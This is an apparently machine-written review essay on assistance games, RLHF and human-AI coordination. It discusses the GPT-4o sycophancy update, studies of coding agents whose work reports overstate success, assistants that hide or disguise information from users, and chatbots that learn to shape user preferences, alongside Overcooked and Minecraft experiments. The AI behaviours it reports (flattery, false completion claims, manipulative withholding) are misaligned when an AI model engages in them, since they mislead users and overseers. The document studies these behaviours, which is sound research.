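In April 2025 OpenAI unintentionally tried something similar on real users. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

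According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had not intended this result, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it clearly went against the company's own guidelines for its models.

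The checks before release failed for much the same reason as the training. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. In Lang's terms, the company used a measure of J_obs to check a model that it had partly trained to raise J_obs. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy.

Users could see the flattery, but when they rated a response they couldn't see how the advice would turn out. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode fits the model if one counts the future as part of what the user doesn't observe. But OpenAI made several changes in the same update, and it says only that user ratings likely amplified the shift.

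### Is feedback training really to blame?

AI assistants are still sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 AI models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave people more reasons for the choice they were already leaning towards than against it, and this imbalance showed no trend over time.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that most of the sycophancy in the models they tested was present before preference training, although the usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward agreement. They tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After learning to predict text and imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training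 raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four, and made no difference in one.

This seriously weakens the case for treating chatbot sycophancy as confirmation of the theory. The theorem describes what happens when training maximises apparent value. It doesn't imply that a model without such training will be frank. Still, the three models learned from fixed sets of comparisons, whereas OpenAI had added ratings from its own users. Feedback may also have had an indirect influence, since developers often train models to imitate answers from existing models, which may themselves have had preference training.

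### Reports of work that wasn't done

A coding agent's report on its own work is a better test than flattery, because researchers can check it against the record of what the agent did. It also resembles Lang's setting, since few developers follow every command and most rely on the summary. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

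Of 339 claims that an agent withdrew after the user challenged it, 69% overstated the agent's success. In one case, the agent said it had made sure that a program's database tables would exist, but the user restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent's code had discarded every instruction to create a table because each began with a comment. Users had to send an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out a false claim.

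The errors tend to be in the direction the theory predicts. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the record. In all nine reports that conflicted with the record, the agents had claimed that the work was complete. There were no conflicts in the 21 reports where agents admitted partial completion or failure.

But an agent that assumed its code worked would produce the same pattern without any training on ratings. Some of the mistakes also did not make the agent look better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, though its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 on one of them. Neither study traced the false reports to the agents' training. Doing so would require training two copies of an agent, one on users' ratings of its reports and one on checks of the work itself, and comparing their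 reports.

### Prediction or explanation?

Whether the theory foresaw any of this depends on which behaviour one has in mind.

| Behaviour | Early observation | Formal result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators misjudge a simulated robot hand | 2017 | February 2024 |
| Language models repeat users' views | 2022 | February 2024 |
| Feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing | September 2024 | February 2024 |
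| An assistant lies to simulated users about a failed booking | November 2024 | February 2024 |
| ChatGPT becomes more sycophantic after an update that adds user ratings | April 2025 | February 2024 |

The theory explained sycophancy after researchers had already observed it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and that Sharma and colleagues then studied the problem in five assistants. The theory's central idea also came from earlier work. Lang and colleagues trace it to a robot hand whose movements evaluators misread and to a 2021 proposal for getting AI systems to reveal what they know.

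The hidden error message example comes closer to being a prediction, because it appeared nine months before the booking experiment and well before coding agents became common. But Williams and colleagues knew of Lang's work and built a situation that would reward lying, so their result is more a demonstration than an independent test.

The most distinctive predictions have not yet been tested on people. Developers could have learned from an informal warning that assistants would hide failures, but only the formal model predicts that hiding stops helping the assistant above a certain level of suspicion, and that suspicious users will get overjustification instead. Wen and colleagues could have tested this by telling some evaluators in advance that the language model often made things up, and then training on their ratings.

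### Changing what the user wants

An assistant can also earn better ratings by changing the person who gives them. An ordinary assistance game rules this out because the user's reward parameter θ is fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) drops that assumption. It extends the MDP with a set of possible reward functions R_θ, where θ can change over time and the assistant's actions can affect it. The same event may then be good under one θ and bad under another.

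Suppose a viewer rates documentaries 6 and quiz shows 4, but would rate quiz shows 9 after watching them for two evenings. Over ten evenings, documentaries would total 60 points and quiz shows 2 × 4 + 8 × 9 = 80. By the viewer's original tastes, the quiz shows are worth only 40. An assistant that maximises the total rating will therefore change the viewer's tastes, while one that goes by the original tastes will choose documentaries. We can't tell from the totals which assistant is right, because the same calculation would also favour helping someone acquire a taste for opera.

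Carroll and colleagues show that existing training methods may reward questionable influence. Tastes can also drift without that incentive, as the comic readers' tastes seem to have. To show that a deployed system does what the theory predicts, one would need evidence that it changes what people want and that its training rewarded it for doing so.

Most of the evidence for the incentive comes from simulations. Williams and colleagues cite two studies of recommender systems, from 2022 and 2023, and add one of their own with a chatbot. In the chatbot study, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as take up smoking. Those who did it enjoyed it and gave better ratings, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

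There is some evidence that real people change, but little about why. According to Yang, Zehr and colleagues, earlier research found that talking to sycophantic models made people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the model. They also mention a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o. A company could profit from such dependence, but that doesn't show its model learned to create it. The Chinese video platform's bedtime campaign doesn't establish the cause either, because Luo and colleagues don't attribute its lasting effect to new tastes.

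### Would a shared payoff keep the assistant honest?

Laidlaw and colleagues, who offer their Minecraft assistant as an alternative to RLHF, argue that an assistant gains nothing by fooling the user in an assistance game. The models that Wen trained on true correctness support this, but that training used known correct answers. Without them, an assistant must infer θ from the user's behaviour while allowing for what the user could not see. If it takes approval at face value, it can again gain by fooling the user, as in Lang's example.

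Even an assistant that gets this right may withhold information from the user. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case where the assistant doesn't. It installs CUDA on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the user shouldn't run it, and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the user runs the experiment only when it will work, and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore reveals its failures, which is the opposite of what RLHF trained it to do.

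They then give three reasons why hiding information can help the user:

- The assistant knows something that it can't say. If only it knows which versions of CUDA suit the user's other software, it can remove the unsuitable ones from the list of available versions.
- The assistant wants to learn a preference. A user choosing between two similar computers reveals little, so the assistant makes one of them look like a different type and sees which the user picks.
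- The user makes mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational user may choose better with less detail.

An example of the last of these is a user choosing between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact value, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so the user values the better one at 4. With K = 1, a user who reads the manual picks correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an average of about 3.86. A user who reads the summary picks correctly 98% of the time and averages 3.93. The gain is tiny, and it depends on the assumption that people err more when they think less is at stake.

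Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Such a user learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because the shortened list shows which versions will work. A user who doesn't know the policy may believe that the other versions don't exist. Disguising the computer is harder to defend, because it works only if the user believes the description.

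A shared payoff isn't enough to ensure that an assistant has no reason to hide information from the user. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never has to hide anything if it knows nothing that the user doesn't and the user plays their best strategy. If both have private knowledge, the assistant still never has to hide anything as long as each can tell the other everything without reducing the payoff and each understands what the other means. They didn't test any of this on people. In their simulations, an assistant choosing which of five products to hide had more reason to hide some as its private knowledge grew. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, effectively making the choice for the user.

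Coding agents can already tell the user everything, since they can write at any length. But reading takes time, so developers rely on the agent's summary instead of reading the rest.

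## Do assistance games still work with large tasks and real users?

Emmons and colleagues studied problems small enough to solve exactly, with users whose behaviour they had specified. An assistant for a whole project faces far more possible goals, and its users don't follow a formula. A 2019 experiment with a cooking game showed that an assistant trained only with copies of itself can do badly with people.

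### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, adapted the video game Overcooked for research. Two cooks share a gridworld kitchen and try to serve as many onion soups as they can before the game ends. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both cooks know the goal, so this isn't an assistance game. It tests only whether an assistant can coordinate with its partner.

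Developers often train game-playing programs by self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent who plays worse than expected only makes winning easier, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the assistant picks a plan worth 8 points if its partner makes the best move, but the partner makes a different move and they get 1 point.

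Self-play also produced rigid habits. In one kitchen with two pots, the assistant used only the top pot and waited for it while the user filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it relied on its partner moving in a particular direction, and it kept bumping into people until they gave way.

The researchers also trained a program to imitate people, using about 16 recorded games per kitchen, and then trained an assistant to cook with it. Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one kind of assistant. The assistant trained with the imitation scored significantly higher than one trained by self-play (p = 0.01), doing better in three kitchens and about as well in the other two. But the researchers had excluded 41 games, many because the participant was testing the assistant's limits instead of cooking. With all the data included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance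 (p = 0.06).

The advantage was larger with simulated users than with real people. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned the self-play assistant's habits and worked around them, which the simulated users couldn't do. Testing with simulated users can therefore make a bad assistant look worse than it is.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, measured the problem using AI partners. They trained ten assistants separately by self-play and paired each with the others. They then repeated the training, but started each practice game from a situation that had come up when two separately trained assistants played together.

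| Kitchen | Score with itself | Score with a stranger | Score with a stranger after the wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The assistants still practised only with copies of themselves, yet most of the loss disappeared. Gessler and colleagues conclude that self-play assistants fail mainly because an unfamiliar partner puts them in situations they have never seen. Carroll and colleagues had considered whether practising with an erratic imitation simply exposed their assistant to more situations, but thought this an unlikely explanation for their result. That explanation now looks more plausible, although the later test involved no people.

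### Practising with many partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained their assistant with more varied partners. They first trained 32 cooks by self-play and saved a copy of each at three stages: untrained, half as good as it would become, and fully trained. The assistant then learned to work with all 96 copies.

In a study with 114 people, teams with this assistant delivered more dishes than teams with one trained by self-play or one trained with an imitation of people (p < 0.001 for each), and people preferred it. Its performance depended on practising with less skilled partners. When paired with a program that imitated people, the assistant made 10.6 deliveries after practising with cooks from all three stages of training, but only 4.7 after practising with fully trained cooks alone. With a partner that acted at random, it made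 8.6 and 1.0 deliveries, respectively.

This seemed to show that an assistant doesn't need data from people. But when Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested assistants with real players in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, those trained on human data did better than those trained on simulated partners, especially in a more complex kitchen. They also trained a model to generate new partners by blending the styles of those it had seen, which improved results with either kind of data. The findings may differ because Strouse and colleagues trained a single imitation of human players on half of only five recorded games per kitchen, so it captured a narrow sample of how people cook.

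Some later assistants matched or beat human partners, at least in one kitchen. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four assistants with 25 users in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only one beat the average score of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner, and only narrowly (p = 0.045). In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), newer assistants played with 40 people and still generally scored lower than they did with AI partners.

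By 2026, more than 700 papers had used Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Almost all tested assistants in the same kitchens used to train them. Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens during training, and also trained their assistant to predict what would happen next in the game, which requires anticipating the partner. In two kitchens where it had not trained, 73 people scored higher with it than with any of five other assistants, four of which had trained in those kitchens. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

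Coding agents have since done well without this special training. For *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave agents two hours to write a program that would play well with strangers. They used Gessler's harder version of the game, in which cooks can't see everything and may have to learn a recipe by watching their partner. In one such kitchen, self-play assistants scored 172 with themselves and 36 with strangers. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196. The strangers were other programs written by the same model, which may cook in similar ways, but programs by different models also worked well together. Chirra and colleagues didn't test the programs with people, and they warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective human-AI cooperation.

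Training with varied partners doesn't solve the problem if the user wants something unusual. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a user who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An assistant trained by Strouse's method adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. It practiced with partners who cooked differently but all wanted the same points, whereas in an assistance game the assistant is also uncertain about the user's goal.

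### A building task with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether assistance games could work with far more goals than earlier researchers had tried. In their version of Minecraft, only the user sees the plan of a house. Both the user and the assistant can place and break blocks in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of nine materials or air. A correct change earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

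There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but most are meaningless arrangements of blocks. The plans came from a collection of houses that people had built, so the assistant could learn what houses tend to look like. The researchers then tested it on houses it hadn't seen in training. It could dig a foundation while knowing little about the plan, but it needed much more specific information to add decorations.

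The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that shifts an assistant's behaviour towards actions that have earned more reward. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. If its guess about a block is right with probability p, placing the block earns an average of 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so in its early games it mostly learns to stop building. The reward also depends on what the user does, which makes the assistant's contribution hard to detect.

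Rewarding the assistant only for its own moves helped slightly, but it changed the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the user from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can calculate the result of every move, but an assistant doesn't know which house the user wants or what the user will do next. AssistanceZero fills these gaps as follows:

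1. A neural network reads the history of the game and estimates how likely each material is at every position in the finished house. It also predicts the user's next action.
2. The search tries an assistant action that looks promising or that it has seldom tried.
3. It draws a user action from the predicted probabilities and works out what the building would look like next.
4. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals: R̂ = Σ p(θ|h)·R(s, a_U, a_A; θ), where h is the history so far.
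5. It repeats this many times, looking further ahead, and favours the actions that turn out best.

For example, if the network predicts with 80% probability that a position should hold wood, placing wood there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant should wait. After a training game, the researchers train the network on the real plan, so its predictions can improve even if the assistant built nothing.

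The table shows results with a simulated user that imitated people.

| Assistant | House completed | User's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with adjusted rewards and extra training signals | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Training PPO to predict the goal as well didn't make it a good assistant, so planning with the predictions seems to matter too. The search helped during training, but the assistant performed just as well with it switched off afterwards. A version without memory of earlier moves built nothing useful, which makes sense because a single view of a half-finished house leaves out much of the evidence about what the user wants.

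### Which simulated user makes the best training partner?

AssistanceZero needs a simulated user for training. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such users. Two had learned to maximise reward, three imitated people, and three combined imitation with planning. The imitation data came from only 18 games played by five people, and an experienced player acted as the assistant in half of the games. The table shows both reward maximisers and the best predictor from each of the other two groups.

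| Simulated user | Error in predicting people's moves | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

An error of 1.89 means the model typically gave a person's actual move a probability of about 15%. An error of 12.23 means a probability of about one in 200,000, which is worse than treating all of the game's 20,000 or so actions as equally likely. The PPO model gave a high probability to efficient building moves, but people often built inefficiently.

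The imitation model predicted people's individual moves best but built poorly, because its small mistakes accumulated and led to situations missing from the human examples. Adding planning kept it building towards the finished house. The amount of planning had to be tuned, because with more, the simulated user built faster than people and predicted their moves less well, and with less, it built too slowly.

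The researchers then trained an assistant with each simulated user and tested it with all eight. Imitation with planning produced the best assistants, and reward maximisers produced the worst. The best predictor was not the best training partner. Similarly, Milli and Dragan's better predictions of people's steps had not led to better guesses about what those people wanted. But all eight test partners were simulations, and real people tried only one of these assistants, so the ranking may be different with people.

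### Sixteen people and sixteen houses

Before testing with people, Laidlaw and colleagues used a simulated user to compare AssistanceZero with two alternatives modelled on how developers train language models. The first learned to predict the user's next move, much as early Copilot predicted code. The second started from that model and learned to imitate an expert assistant. They built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, respectively, while AssistanceZero built 26% and cut the user's building actions from 245 to 179.

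Sixteen people then each built a house five times, once for practice and then in random order with no assistant, the imitation-trained assistant, AssistanceZero and a human expert. The expert couldn't see the plan either. Participants rated the helpfulness of each assistant from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
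| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the user broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. Nobody had programmed this response. AssistanceZero treated each broken block as evidence about the user's plan, and blocks in the same row of a wall tend to belong together.

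This is the strongest evidence so far that an assistant trained in a large assistance game can help real people, but the study made the assistant's task easier in several ways. Each person built the same house repeatedly, so their moves were probably more practised than a first-time builder's. The random order stops this from favouring one assistant over another, but it doesn't make the behaviour more typical. The game also displayed the plan as a transparent outline, so users already knew what Chan and colleagues would call the best arm, never had to decide what they wanted, and had no reason to change their minds.

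The researchers also defined the reward. Each misplaced block subtracted one point, whether it obstructed the front door or sat unnoticed at the back, so the assistant never had to learn which mistakes mattered more to the user. As in Fern and colleagues' doorman game, counting actions doesn't measure the demands on the user's attention.

The comparison with language-model training is also incomplete. The imitation-trained assistant was trained on 10,000 simulated games but only nine games of expert help. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings, but nine games is still very little data. They didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF because they saw no good way to apply it. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater would struggle to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. The study therefore doesn't show whether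 an assistance game would beat the methods developers use for chatbots.

### From houses to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to train a chatbot in an assistance game. Messages would take the place of building moves, and the hidden goal would be a written task description that the user has but the assistant doesn't. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could judge the work instead, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs even if the user never noticed them.

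As in other assistance games, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions and less to gain from only appearing to succeed. Both advantages depend on how accurately the judging model evaluates answers. If it accepts plausible but wrong answers, the assistant can learn to mislead it.

Some researchers already train language models over whole conversations. CollabLLM's success with real users supports looking beyond the next reply, but it doesn't show whether keeping explicit probabilities for the user's possible goals, as AssistanceZero does, would help. DiscoverLLM, whose simulated users discovered what they wanted as they went along, barely beat the model it started from when real writers used it.

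These methods work only as well as their simulated users. Zhou and colleagues found such users too cooperative, which makes a poor assistant look better. Simulated users can also make a good assistant look worse, as Carroll's simulated cook did.

The Minecraft results suggest why a realistic simulated user is hard to build. A language model told to complete a task may resemble the reward maximisers, which were much more efficient than people. One trained only to imitate real messages may resemble the pure imitation model, whose moves were plausible individually but strayed from the house it was meant to build. Laidlaw and colleagues propose giving the language model a task and possibly also training it on real chats, which is roughly the combination that worked best in Minecraft.

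The Overcooked results suggest adding a wider variety of users, including some who are bad at explaining what they want. But Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number of practice partners. A kitchen with six possible actions allows far fewer kinds of partner than a conversation does. Liang's method of generating new partners from old ones may help, but a developer would still need to test with real users to find out which kinds were missing.

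### What the new learning guarantees assume

In all of this work, an assistant trains with simulated users and then assists real ones. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a user and an assistant learning to work together from scratch. In July 2026 they published the first efficient learning methods with proven performance guarantees for repeated assistance games.

In each round, the user has one of N possible preferences and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The actions have no agreed meaning at first, so the two have to develop a code while trying to earn reward.

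There are too many possible codes to search them all. With only ten preferences and five actions each, there are 5¹⁰ ways for the user to behave and 5⁵ ways for the assistant to respond, or about 30 billion combinations. The proof describes the problem more simply, treating the assistant's policy as a menu that lists one response for each user action. The user picks whichever item is best for the current preference. Adding an item to a long menu helps no more than adding it to a short one. This property is called submodularity, and when it holds, efficient methods can find fairly good menus.

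"Fairly good" means at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. If that pair averages 0.9 a round, the guaranteed average approaches 0.57. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

Learning can also be slow. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% target grows as T^(3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. With five actions each for the user and assistant, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the limit on the shortfall is no lower than the worst possible shortfall until about 390,000 rounds. If the two agree in advance on how to translate sequences of user actions into assistant policies, the total shortfall grows only as √T, so halving the average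 takes about four times as many rounds.

The guarantee requires several things that real users and assistants seldom provide:

- The user follows a particular learning algorithm, which works out a joint plan from past preferences and changes it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.
- The assistant sees the reward after every round. In Chan and colleagues' bandit, by contrast, it never does.
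- Preferences can change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the game starts, so nothing the assistant does can influence them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on what anyone can learn without this condition.
- Each round is a single exchange, with no half-built house to carry over to the next.

Even if people met these conditions, the method would be too slow for a task like Laidlaw's. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of possible preferences, which is manageable for a thousand preferences but not for 10⁴⁰⁰. AssistanceZero can handle that many because houses resemble one another, so a network can learn which walls usually go with which roofs. But it has no comparable guarantee when a user wants a house unlike any in its training data.
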